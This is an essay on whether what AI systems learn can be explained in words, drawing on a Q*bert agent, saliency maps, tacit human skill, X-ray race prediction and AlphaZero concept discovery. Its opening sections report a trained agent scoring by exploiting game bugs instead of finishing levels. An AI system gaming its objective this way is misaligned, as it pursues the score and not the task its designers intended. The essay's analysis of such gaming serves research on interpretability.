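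The other two training runs used the same method for the same length of time but scored far below a million points. Any explanation of "the Q*bert agent" therefore covers one of three networks, in roughly a quarter of its games.

### People can describe the trick and teach it

Both behaviours can be described in a few plain sentences. Players also turned the description of the blinking pyramid into instructions. In a forum thread titled *qbert infinite points*, started by mckafka99 (2018), a player called gsampson35 reported by early April 2018 that he had done it on his own console. He advised following the agent's pattern, pausing for a split second when the level ends and then moving, while staying within the bottom two rows. He added that "there really isnt much to it". He had also posted a video, so readers could watch the technique as well as read about it.

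Other players worked out more details. Atari Compendium's *Q*BERT*, a list of the game's tricks and bugs, notes that copying the agent's exact moves does not work. A red Coily appears, and the next round starts normally. The outcome depends on the short pause before the first jump. Once the pyramid is blinking, the character can climb higher only by jumping while its cube is blue. It can return to the normal game by hopping onto the remaining disc at the lower left.

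These rules may also explain some of the apparent randomness. If the game permits certain jumps only at certain moments, an agent that keeps pushing the joystick will move irregularly even if its choices follow a simple pattern. Nobody has checked this for the Freiburg network, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the erratic hopping as evidence of a strategy too subtle to describe in words.

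### Why the game responded as it did

The researchers' "reason unknown to us" referred to the game. They did not know why the 1983 cartridge behaved as it did, and a complete account of the neural network would not have explained it. Alphr also quotes them as saying they did not know the precise conditions under which the bug appears.

The conference version of the paper reports that the bug also occurs on an original Atari console, which answers people who suspected that the game itself had no bug. One player, commenting on Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs* (2018), argued that the fault probably lay in the emulator, the software that imitates the console on a modern computer.

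Warren Davis, one of the game's creators, commented on the case on Twitter, according to TechSpot's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q*bert bug*. BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game* quotes him as saying that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" and that he would not expect it in the arcade version. But Davis had worked on the arcade original and said he was not familiar with the code of the home version, which Arcade History credits to another programmer, Dave Hampton. His puzzlement therefore does not mean that the bug baffled the person who wrote the code.

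A player called ChildOfCv posted the most detailed explanation in July 2020, in the thread *ai beats qbert in all new way* (LS650, 2018). According to this theory, the game stores the horizontal positions of falling objects in consecutive memory cells, one for each row of the pyramid below the top, and the next cell holds the timer for the end-of-round bonus.

Coily's movement depends on a counter that runs down. When the counter reaches 7, the game picks a neighbouring cube in the direction of the player's character, and at 0 it moves Coily there. Finishing a round sets the counter to 32. If the round finishes between the pick and the move, the counter passes 7 a second time, so the game picks again and Coily moves two rows instead of one.

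In the agent's pattern, the round ended with the character on the bottom row and Coily just above it. Two steps down would take Coily to a seventh row, which does not exist. The game would then store Coily's position in the next memory cell, where the bonus timer is. The game would keep overwriting the timer, so the countdown would never reach zero and the round would never end. The theory also explains why Coily vanishes from the screen while its noises continue.

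ChildOfCv called this "just a theory" and had not yet watched the memory cells during the glitch, which would be the decisive test. A player called FujiSkunk lent it some support in the other thread, remembering that Coily always seemed to be on the board when the bug appeared. The theory does not obviously explain why the short pause matters. But if it is roughly right, the cause is simple to state: Coily lands on a row that doesn't exist, and its position overwrites the clock. This part of the mystery lasted because few people had examined the code, which is the first of the four reasons why words might fail.

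### Had no human found it?

Several reports presented both tricks as ones no human had found. The BBC wrote that no human player "is believed to have ever uncovered the tricks". Leswing wrote in *A computer was trained to play Qbert and immediately broke the game* that the computer broke the game "in a way no human ever has".

The claim is false for the jump trick, which the researchers later called a known bug. Atari Compendium describes a similar trick, credited to a player named Tom E. Swingle, in which the character jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right with Coily close behind. A player can use it to push the score past 100,000, where the counter starts again, without leaving the first pyramid. In the agent's version, the character jumps off to the left from a cube near the top.

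The claim is better supported for the blinking pyramid, but not completely. The conference version of the paper calls this bug "previously unknown", and Atari Compendium credits the Freiburg researchers with it. But the site's general rule, given in its *EASTER EGGS (and more!)*, is to credit the earliest known published account, so the credit does not establish that nobody had seen the bug before. Two players said they had. One recalled seeing the blinking once on a real console without knowing how he had caused it. The other, FujiSkunk, said it had happened to him often enough that he knew it was a bug. He used to push the joystick during the bonus countdown to get a quick start on the next level, and sometimes fell off the pyramid before he could use the glitch. He doubted that he had ever noticed the extra points.

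Both players wrote after watching the agent's video, and memory is unreliable in such cases. Still, their accounts are plausible, because pushing the joystick early is an ordinary thing to do. Most likely, people occasionally triggered the bug but never learned to use it, and the training procedure was the first to turn it into a way of scoring. Unlike human players, the procedure tried 798 variations in every round and automatically kept changes that raised the score, whether or not anyone noticed what had happened.

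MIT Technology Review took the case as a reminder that people may need to limit which strategies AI systems can use. That concern applies whether or not anyone can explain the strategy. The Freiburg researchers could have seen the need for limits just by knowing that their score counted points from bugs as well as from completed levels.

### What the network reacted to

We still do not know what in the agent's input led it to choose each action. Chrabaszcz and colleagues watched their agents play and described what they saw, but they did not examine the networks' activations or change the screen to see how the actions would change. They had no particular reason to, because their paper was about training methods.

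Inverse wrote that researchers don't really know why such agents perform as they do because the agents learn by "black-box methods." But "black box" here means that the training procedure uses only the final score and ignores what happens inside the network. Researchers can inspect a network trained this way just as well as any other.

Even some of the researchers' descriptions go beyond what they could see. In Seaquest, a submarine game, their agent kept shooting until it ran out of oxygen. They wrote that it was "not able to detect the lack of oxygen". That may be true, but the network might instead have detected the low oxygen without having learned to surface. Both explanations fit the agent's behavior, and only an experiment on the network could tell them apart.

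The design of the Q*bert network rules out some explanations. Its input is four screens covering only about a fifth of a second, and it has no other memory, so it can respond to having just finished the level only if traces of this are still on the screen. It also receives no colour, so it could at most respond to a change in brightness where a human player would see a cube turn blue.

The network may respond to the blinking, or to Coily's position just before the round ends. It may also have learned something close to a fixed routine, choosing each move with little regard for the details of the screen. After the first part of training, each of the three networks scored exactly the same in all of its 30 test games. This suggests a routine, but it could also mean that the random wait at the start made no difference to how the game unfolded. The wait did matter for the final network, since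 the same weights produced both the eight huge scores and the 22 low ones.

### Saliency maps

A popular way to investigate such questions at the time was the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of the screen with the most influence on a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time. If I is the original input, I′ the input with the blurred patch and π the list of numbers that the network computes for the possible actions, the importance of the patch is

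S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

which is half the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a network gives 2.0 to "left" and 1.0 to "right". Blurring Coily changes these numbers to 1.0 and 1.5, so S = ½ (1² + 0.5²) = 0.625. Blurring an empty corner changes each number by 0.1, so S is only 0.01. Repeating this across the screen produces a map on which Coily glows and the corner stays dark.

Such maps can expose a crude shortcut. In one experiment, Greydanus and colleagues added a patch of pixels that revealed a skilled program's next move. The map of an agent trained with this hint highlighted the patch, though someone who only watched the agent play might have thought it had learned the game.

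Other researchers soon found problems with saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested several kinds on image classifiers. Some maps hardly changed when the researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, so those maps could not have shown what the network had learned. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) examined how people interpret maps of Atari agents. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a good strategy is to open a tunnel through the wall. Maps highlighted the tunnel, and observers concluded that the agent had learned to aim for it. But when the researchers moved the tunnel sideways, the highlighting did not reliably move with it, so it seemed to depend on the location as well as the tunnel. They concluded that a map can suggest a hypothesis but only an experiment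 can test it.

A simpler limitation is that a map shows where something matters but not what about it matters. If the map highlights Coily, the network may be responding to his distance, his direction or merely the presence of a bright shape. The observer has to put the reason into words, and may well choose the one a human player would have.

### Policies that people can read

Another approach is to build an agent whose policy people can read from the start. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their system first lists the objects on the screen and their positions. It then computes relations between them, such as the distance from the ball to the paddle, and chooses an action from these relations alone. The researchers can convert this policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions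 that ends in an action.

In Pong, one of the simplest Atari games, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. With this approach, the readable policy relied on the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This was surprising because the natural explanation of a good player is that it watches the ball and moves its paddle to meet it. But the game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. When the researchers then hid the opponent from ordinary agents that had learned from pixels, those agents played far worse, although the ball was still visible.

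"It follows the opponent's paddle" is a short English sentence about an ordinary object. Researchers had trained agents on Pong for years without discovering that they depended on the opponent's paddle, because the agents won and the explanation that they followed the ball fitted every game they played. Saliency maps did not settle the matter either, because researchers would expect both paddles and the ball to light up. Delfosse and colleagues could also correct the fault by removing the opponent's paddle from the policy's permitted inputs and retraining it.

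The 2025 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are Not Even Close to Human Intelligence* suggests that Pong is not an isolated case. The researchers tested agents on simplified versions of Atari games, which should be no harder for anyone who understands the originals. People cope well with such changes, but the agents' scores fell sharply, which the researchers attribute to a widespread reliance on shortcuts.

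A readable policy can use only the objects and relations that people choose to list. If a successful strategy depends on something else, such as a flicker that nobody thought to include, the policy either fails to learn the strategy or approximates it with what is listed. Similarly, the Frogger generator could use only words that players had used. A readable policy for Q*bert would also be a new agent. Its decision tree would explain its own moves, but it would explain the Freiburg network's moves only if the two responded in the same way when someone changed the screen.

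Researchers could also experiment on the Freiburg network directly, if they still have its weights, or on a newly trained one that finds the same bug. They could start with the 30 test games, find the first moment when a successful game and a failed one diverge, and copy parts of one screen into the other until the action changes. If moving Coily by one cube changes the action, the explanation will be a sentence about Coily. If the action instead depends on small changes in brightness all over the screen, people may have no name for the cue, or may not even see it.

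## Cues that people or machines use but people cannot name

People relied on cues they could not name long before neural networks existed, and experiments show that they can fail to name a cue for more than one reason.

### Skills without sentences

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished "knowing that" from "knowing how". Someone who knows that whales are mammals can state the fact, but someone who knows how to tell jokes may be unable to give a single rule for making a good one. Ryle argued that skilled action can't always come from consulting a rule first, because people can choose and apply a rule well or badly. Doing this well would require another rule, and so on without end, so at some point a skilled person must act without consulting one.

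The argument shows that performers need no sentence in mind, but an observer might still be able to write one. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, called such knowledge tacit, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples, which Yampolskiy also uses, is that people recognise a face without being able to say how. But Polanyi added that a witness can convey much of this knowledge to the police, with hardly any description, by choosing matching pictures of noses, mouths and other features.

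Polanyi used the example of a cyclist to show that describing a skill is different from teaching it. A formula from physics gives how sharply a rider must turn, at a given speed and angle of lean, to stay upright. Few cyclists know it, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

### People who name the wrong cause

People who don't know why they made a choice often give a reason anyway. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by picked the best-quality pair from four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and explained their choice. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

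The shoppers already had words for this cue, since anyone could see which pair was on the right and say so, but they didn't know that it had influenced them.

In another of the studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs doubled the average frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. Instead, they gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide".

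Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for someone holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. After they had been stuck for several minutes, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Maier had first given some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them said that this had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

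Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice, so their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be obvious. Claude's account of how it adds numbers also fits this pattern, since it described the method taught in schools.

The studies have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson admit. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. The stocking result also describes shoppers as a group. Some would have picked the right-hand pair wherever it lay, so they were correct to deny that its position influenced them. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism with the view of the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who wrote in 1984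 that verbal reports can be "a rich source of data" when researchers combine them with other evidence.

### Sexing day-old chicks

Chick sexing long seemed a good example of a skill that could not be put into words. Egg producers want to remove male chicks soon after hatching, but visible differences such as the comb appear only a month later. A professional sexer opens the chick's vent, looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, and decides. Professionals sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 per cent accuracy. According to Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, they often claim to have no idea how they do it and just "see" a male or a female.

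Biederman, a vision psychologist, had tried on and off for almost two decades to find the difference between male and female chicks in a published set of 18 pictures. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) describe finding it with the help of Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They asked him to circle the critical area in each picture. They noticed that the genital bump inside the circles bulges outwards in males and is flat or concave in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of this contrast, he agreed that it told the sexes apart.

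They then wrote an instruction sheet that takes about a minute to read. It explains where to find the bump and describes the male's as round, "like a ball or watermelon", and the female's as flattish or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Students and faculty members with no experience sorted the 18 pictures, half of which showed males, before and after reading it. Their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent, or from about 11 to 15 of the 18 pictures. A second group sorted the pictures twice without the sheet, and its accuracy fell from 59.0 to 54.1 per cent.

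Five professionals with decades of practice scored only 72 per cent on the same pictures. But the pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live chick can squeeze the bump and watch it change shape. Biederman and Shiffrar think it highly unlikely that their novices, after a minute of reading, could match professionals at the actual job, which also takes manual skill. The professionals estimated that they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95 per cent accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best, with much of the later time spent on rare types whose bumps don't show the usual contrast.

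The pattern of mistakes is better evidence that the sheet captured part of the expert skill. Before the novices read it, their accuracy on each picture correlated with the professionals' accuracy at only 0.21. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.82, so the two groups tended to get the same pictures wrong. The exact figure is unreliable because there were only five professionals and 18 pictures, but the change is large.

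Some chick sexers already called males "round" and females "pointy", so the profession had words for the difference but lacked a simple lesson on where to look. Trainees learned by sorting live birds and having experts check the results, and none of the professionals recalled seeing a diagram that showed where to look.

### Image patterns that look like nothing

Anybody can see the chick's tiny bump under magnification, but image classifiers can also rely on patterns that people do not notice. Researchers discovered that they could make a classifier fail with an adversarial example, an image whose pixels have been changed so slightly that people see no difference. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that these changes often alter patterns that do help to predict the label. Many researchers had taken adversarial examples for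 a glitch in the network.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal is. If the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature is useful when

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E stands for the average over all images. It is robust if it remains useful after an opponent has made the most damaging small change δ to every image:

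E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose two features each predict a label of +1 or −1 and are right in 90 per cent of images. If a correct prediction scores +1 and a wrong one −1, both features average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. One detects the shape of the ears, which small pixel changes cannot alter, so its worst-case average is still 0.8. The other detects a faint texture that an opponent can always alter to make the feature wrong, so its worst-case average is −1. Ordinary training does not favour the ears, because it uses unaltered images, on which both features are equally accurate.

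Ilyas and colleagues built a training set to show that networks can learn from such fragile patterns alone. They took an image, say of a dog, and picked a different label, say "cat". They then adjusted the pixels within a narrow limit until an ordinary classifier classified it as "cat", and stored the image with that label. To a person, it still looks like a dog with the wrong label. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images.

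| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small images in ten classes, so guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The bottom row is the hardest to explain any other way. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like to people will call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. To score 43.7 and 64.4 per cent, the networks must have learned something else that real cats share with the altered dogs.

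Ilyas and colleagues write that as long as a model relies on these patterns, nobody can expect an explanation that is both faithful and meaningful to people. A caption about ears would be plausible but would leave out part of the cause. They suggest changing the training so that models rely on features people can recognise.

Other researchers have narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of the patterns are entangled with ones people do recognise and may be easier to interpret than they appear. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that some adversarial examples arise in other ways. These objections do not contradict the table, but they mean that some of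 a network's odd responses may not reflect a hidden regularity.

The reason people miss such patterns is also uncertain. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that human eyesight may not be sharp enough, or that people may be unable to grasp fine patterns spread over a whole image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) notes that the patterns look like meaningless noise even when displayed on their own.

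### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Medical images provide cases outside the laboratory. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman's. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect sorting.

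The result interested many eye doctors, but Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated it. Later studies did, though with lower scores. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues used photographs from UK Biobank, a large health database, and their network reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5 per cent. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that the accuracy fell to 78.6 per cent on photographs from elsewhere. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (2021), Munk, Kurmann and colleagues studied a more varied group of clinic patients and obtained AUCs of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans.

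It remains unclear which cue the networks use to predict sex. Korot and colleagues' analysis pointed to the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, whereas Munk and colleagues' pointed to the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A doctor who knows these locations still doesn't know what to look for there. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* instead used colour measurements to calculate an index of sex. People can name everything that goes into such an index, but a network may use something else. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive, even after researchers have applied heat maps and measurements.

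### Race from an X-ray

Researchers have searched harder for the cue in X-rays. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They treat race as a social, political and legal category, not a biological one, so the question is what in the image correlates with how people identify themselves. The networks' AUC on X-rays ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 and stayed high on chest X-rays from other collections. Radiologists perform no better than chance at this task, according to *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

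Gichoya and colleagues then tested the obvious candidate cues. For some, they tried to predict race from each cue alone, and for others they removed the cue from the images or picked patients who did not have it.

| Basis of the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chest X-rays | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
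| X-rays with no recorded disease | about 0.94 |
| X-rays after removal of bone-density information | 0.94 to 0.96 |

The team also degraded the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad areas of light and dark and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. The networks still did well on images heavily filtered in either way, including some that the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. In most cases the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the picture as with the whole. Even at a resolution of four pixels by four, their predictions were better than chance. Covering the regions that saliency maps highlighted lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67. The team could not isolate any feature that explained the results.

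These controls rule out simple explanations more firmly than complicated ones. Body-mass index is a crude measure of the body, so its low score doesn't rule out some finer aspect of build. Gichoya and colleagues removed bone by cutting off the brightest part of the scale, and they admit that traces may have remained. When they trained a network on data with equal rates of disease across groups, its AUC was only 0.75, so disease may play some part. Several cues that are weak individually could also be enough in combination.

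### What later studies found in the X-rays

Part of the signal turned out to be fairly easy to describe. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether it lies in the shades of grey rather than the structure of the body. They reduced each X-ray to a histogram, a count of how many pixels have each shade. Shuffling the pixels would not change the histogram, so it does not show the ribs, lungs or heart. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that the counts alone were enough to identify race. Average brightness does not seem to explain this, since Gichoya and colleagues had found that average pixel values for different tissues gave an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance.

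How staff take the picture also matters. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links predictions of race to technical settings and reports that correcting for these settings makes models less likely to miss disease in some groups. The 2026 review of earlier findings names view position, which is how the patient stands or lies relative to the machine, as a major contributor. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) found that networks given MRI scans of the heart responded most to regions outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and flaws in the image. The networks could still predict race when the researchers removed the heart from the images.

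Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, tried to get the cues directly in English. Their program compares two sets of X-rays. It captions 20 images from each set, and a language model then looks at the captions and images and proposes differences. A further model measures how well each proposed difference c fits every image:

score(c) = average fit in set A − average fit in set B.

To study race, Shen and colleagues trained a new classifier, which was right about 75 per cent of the time. They then compared images it confidently labelled White with images it confidently labelled Asian. The leading differences for the White group included where implanted catheters and breathing tubes ended. For the Asian group, seven of the top ten differences involved normal findings. They conclude that race prediction depends largely on non-biological factors, such as differences in medical practice.

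The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The program found differences between the groups, but nobody erased a catheter to see whether the classifier changed its answer. The program is also biased towards differences people can already describe, because the language model has to put a difference into words before it can be scored. On a benchmark of 57 known differences, the program scored 47 per cent for its first answer, and 23 per cent on the hard cases. Catheters also do not easily explain how some networks succeed with one small patch of an image or with images that no longer look like X-rays. They may be one of several cues, or just the easiest one to put into words.

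### Seeing a cue and having a word for it

The grey-shade counts show that people can exactly describe a cue they cannot see. "The number of pixels at each shade" is ordinary English, and a technician can calculate it for any X-ray, but a radiologist cannot count those pixels by eye. Similarly, people have named infrared light and measure it with instruments, although nobody sees it.

A witness can see a face clearly and recognize it later, but cannot describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. People could agree on a new word for what they see in a face by pointing at examples. Pointing would not help with the fragile patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' images, because a person looking at two versions of the dog doesn't see what has changed.

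Experimenters can tell these cases apart by changing only the suspected cue and seeing whether people notice. People who notice the change must perceive the cue, even if they can only say that one image "looks different". If people keep missing the change after practice, naming the cue will not help a doctor see it, though it may help an engineer measure it. The X-ray studies have not reached this stage because the experimenters do not yet know which cue to change.

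### Are human experts any better at explaining themselves?

Someone might object that AI systems are no worse than people in this respect. Chick sexers could not say how they decided, and the shoppers gave false reasons. Horsey mentions similar claims about chess players, wine tasters and experts in medical diagnosis. People rely on such experts because of their results, so it would be inconsistent to demand explanations from a network when nobody demands them from these experts.

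The usual reply is that human experts share their perception, and much of their training, with the people they teach. Biederman and Shiffrar's sheet could be short because its readers could already tell a bulge from a hollow and only needed to know where to look. Apprentices who never saw such a sheet could still learn from practice with correction, because they saw the same bump in much the same way as their teachers. The novices and professionals also made similar errors, which suggests that shared perception makes mistakes easier to foresee.

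Networks also share cues, but mainly with other networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the images that look mislabelled to people. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones most often fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network. A skill can therefore pass from one network to another through images in which a person sees only wrong labels.

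The reply assumes, however, that people's perception will not improve. Untrained people also did little better than chance at sexing the chicks, although the cue was visible. Shen and colleagues point out that clinicians are not trained to infer race from X-rays, so their failure is weak evidence of what people could learn with practice. A fairer test would give people thousands of labelled images and correct them after each answer. Retinal photographs would suit this test better than X-rays, since few people would want to train doctors to guess race. Chess grandmasters have learned some of a program's ideas from examples, so people would not need a verbal rule to succeed.

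Networks are also easier to study than human experts, because researchers can repeat an experiment on them exactly, which was impossible with Carlson. Biederman and Shiffrar found the chick cue by asking one man to draw circles on 18 pictures, but dozens of controlled tests have not yet produced a full description of the cues for race. The X-ray networks are therefore a stronger example than chick sexing of a cue that is hard to put into words, although the grey-shade counts show that part of the signal can be described.

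## Teaching grandmasters chess ideas found in AlphaZero

Chess and Go are good places to examine the fourth reason why words might fail to explain what an AI system has learned, which is that no human concept matches it. A radiologist may fail to follow an X-ray network because she cannot see what it responds to. In chess and Go, both players can see every piece and know all the rules, so an expert who cannot make sense of a program's move must be missing an idea or a long calculation.

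### Move 37 and the two sets

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and it became the standard example of a machine finding an idea that people had not. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move.

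AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes a lecture in which Been Kim, who studies ways of interpreting neural networks, discussed Move 37. She pictured two overlapping sets, one of everything humans can represent and one of everything machines can, and placed the move in the part that only machines can represent. Kim wants researchers to develop a language that enlarges the overlap. She thinks it would probably not look like any human language, and that different tasks would need different languages.

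Kim, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues later based an experiment on this picture. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; first version released in 2023) uses H for the human set and M for the machine set, so M−H is what only machines know. H covers people's vocabulary, their knowledge and what these enable them to do. An idea can therefore fall outside H because people have no word for it, because nobody has thought of it, or because nobody can carry it out, and only the first of these is about language.

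Move 37 does not show which of these applies. The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how rarely a person would choose the move, not whether a person could understand the reason for it afterwards. A program can also find a surprising move by calculating further ahead than people can, without any new concept. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but set it aside to look for new knowledge and new ways of reasoning with old knowledge.

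Human and machine concepts overlap heavily, at least in chess. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless reports that researchers could calculate many human chess concepts accurately from the network's activations. Many of these concepts became detectable during the period of training when the program's knowledge of openings grew fastest. AlphaZero had apparently rediscovered much of what people already knew, so anyone looking for machine-only concepts has to filter out many familiar ones.

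### How to find a concept without a name

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses the network to explore possible continuations, concentrating on the promising ones. It ends with one preferred line of moves and many lines that it explored but rejected.

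Schut and colleagues reasoned that if an idea lies behind AlphaZero's preferred line of play, some feature should be stronger in the network's activations along that line than along a rejected one. When the plan is to prevent something, the feature can instead be weaker along the preferred line. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

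To find positions that called for advanced ideas, the researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, which predicts that it would score about 61 per cent against the other. The researchers kept positions in which the two versions chose different moves, because what the stronger version had learned last was likely to matter there.

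For each candidate concept, they then solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃.

Here v is the concept, a list with one number for every activation in a chosen layer of the network. The activations after t moves of the preferred line are z⁺ₜ, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ are the activations at the same depth in a worse line that branches off after j moves. The dot product multiplies each number in v by the matching activation and adds the results to give a score for how strongly the concept is present. T is the length of the line, and T̃, usually T − 5, is the latest point at which a worse line may branch off. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.

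The expression ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the numbers in v, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it small pushes most of the numbers to zero, so the concept leaves out whatever is irrelevant. As written, the condition also holds when every number in v is zero, so a working version has to require the preferred line to score higher by some margin.

Suppose a layer has only three activations, which are (3, 1, 2) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 2.5) in the worse one, and the margin is 1. The list (0.5, 0, 0) scores the lines 1.5 and 0.5, so the difference just meets the margin. The list (0, 0, −2) also meets it, with scores of −4 and −5, but its numbers have a larger total when signs are ignored. The procedure therefore picks (0.5, 0, 0), and the "concept" is whatever the first activation responds to. In the real network, one of the layers searched has 16,384 activations, and each concept has to satisfy many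 such comparisons at once.

Schut and colleagues chose which layers to study by feeding the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games, then counting the independent directions in which the activations varied. In layer 19, they found 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. In layer 23, which feeds into the choice of move, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. They treat these counts as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts, and the higher counts as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain ideas that human games lack. But the differences are only about 5 and 3 per cent, and a direction in the activations need not be a concept, so the comparison by itself is weak evidence for M−H.

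### Keeping what is teachable and new

The search produced many candidates, including concepts that were already familiar and patterns that fitted only one position. Since a concept has to be teachable, Schut and colleagues first tested whether a machine could learn them.

To test whether each candidate concept could be taught, the researchers used an earlier copy of AlphaZero, saved during training. They looked for the latest copy whose top-ranked move matched the finished program's in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions relevant to the concept. Such a copy could play chess but had not yet learned the concept. They trained it to reproduce the finished program's move probabilities on some positions that exemplified the concept, and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained a second copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

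The pupils that studied the concept improved faster than those that studied random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. They also got better at random positions, so they learned something beyond the concept.

This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link the figure to the 20 per cent requirement for choosing a pupil. The stage may therefore have removed many candidates because they had no suitable pupil, rather than because a pupil studied them and failed to learn them.

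The second filter was for novelty. The researchers worked out the main directions in the activations for human games, u₁ʰ, u₂ʰ and so on, and did the same for AlphaZero's games, u₁ᵃ, u₂ᵃ and so on. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the first k directions of either kind:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖².

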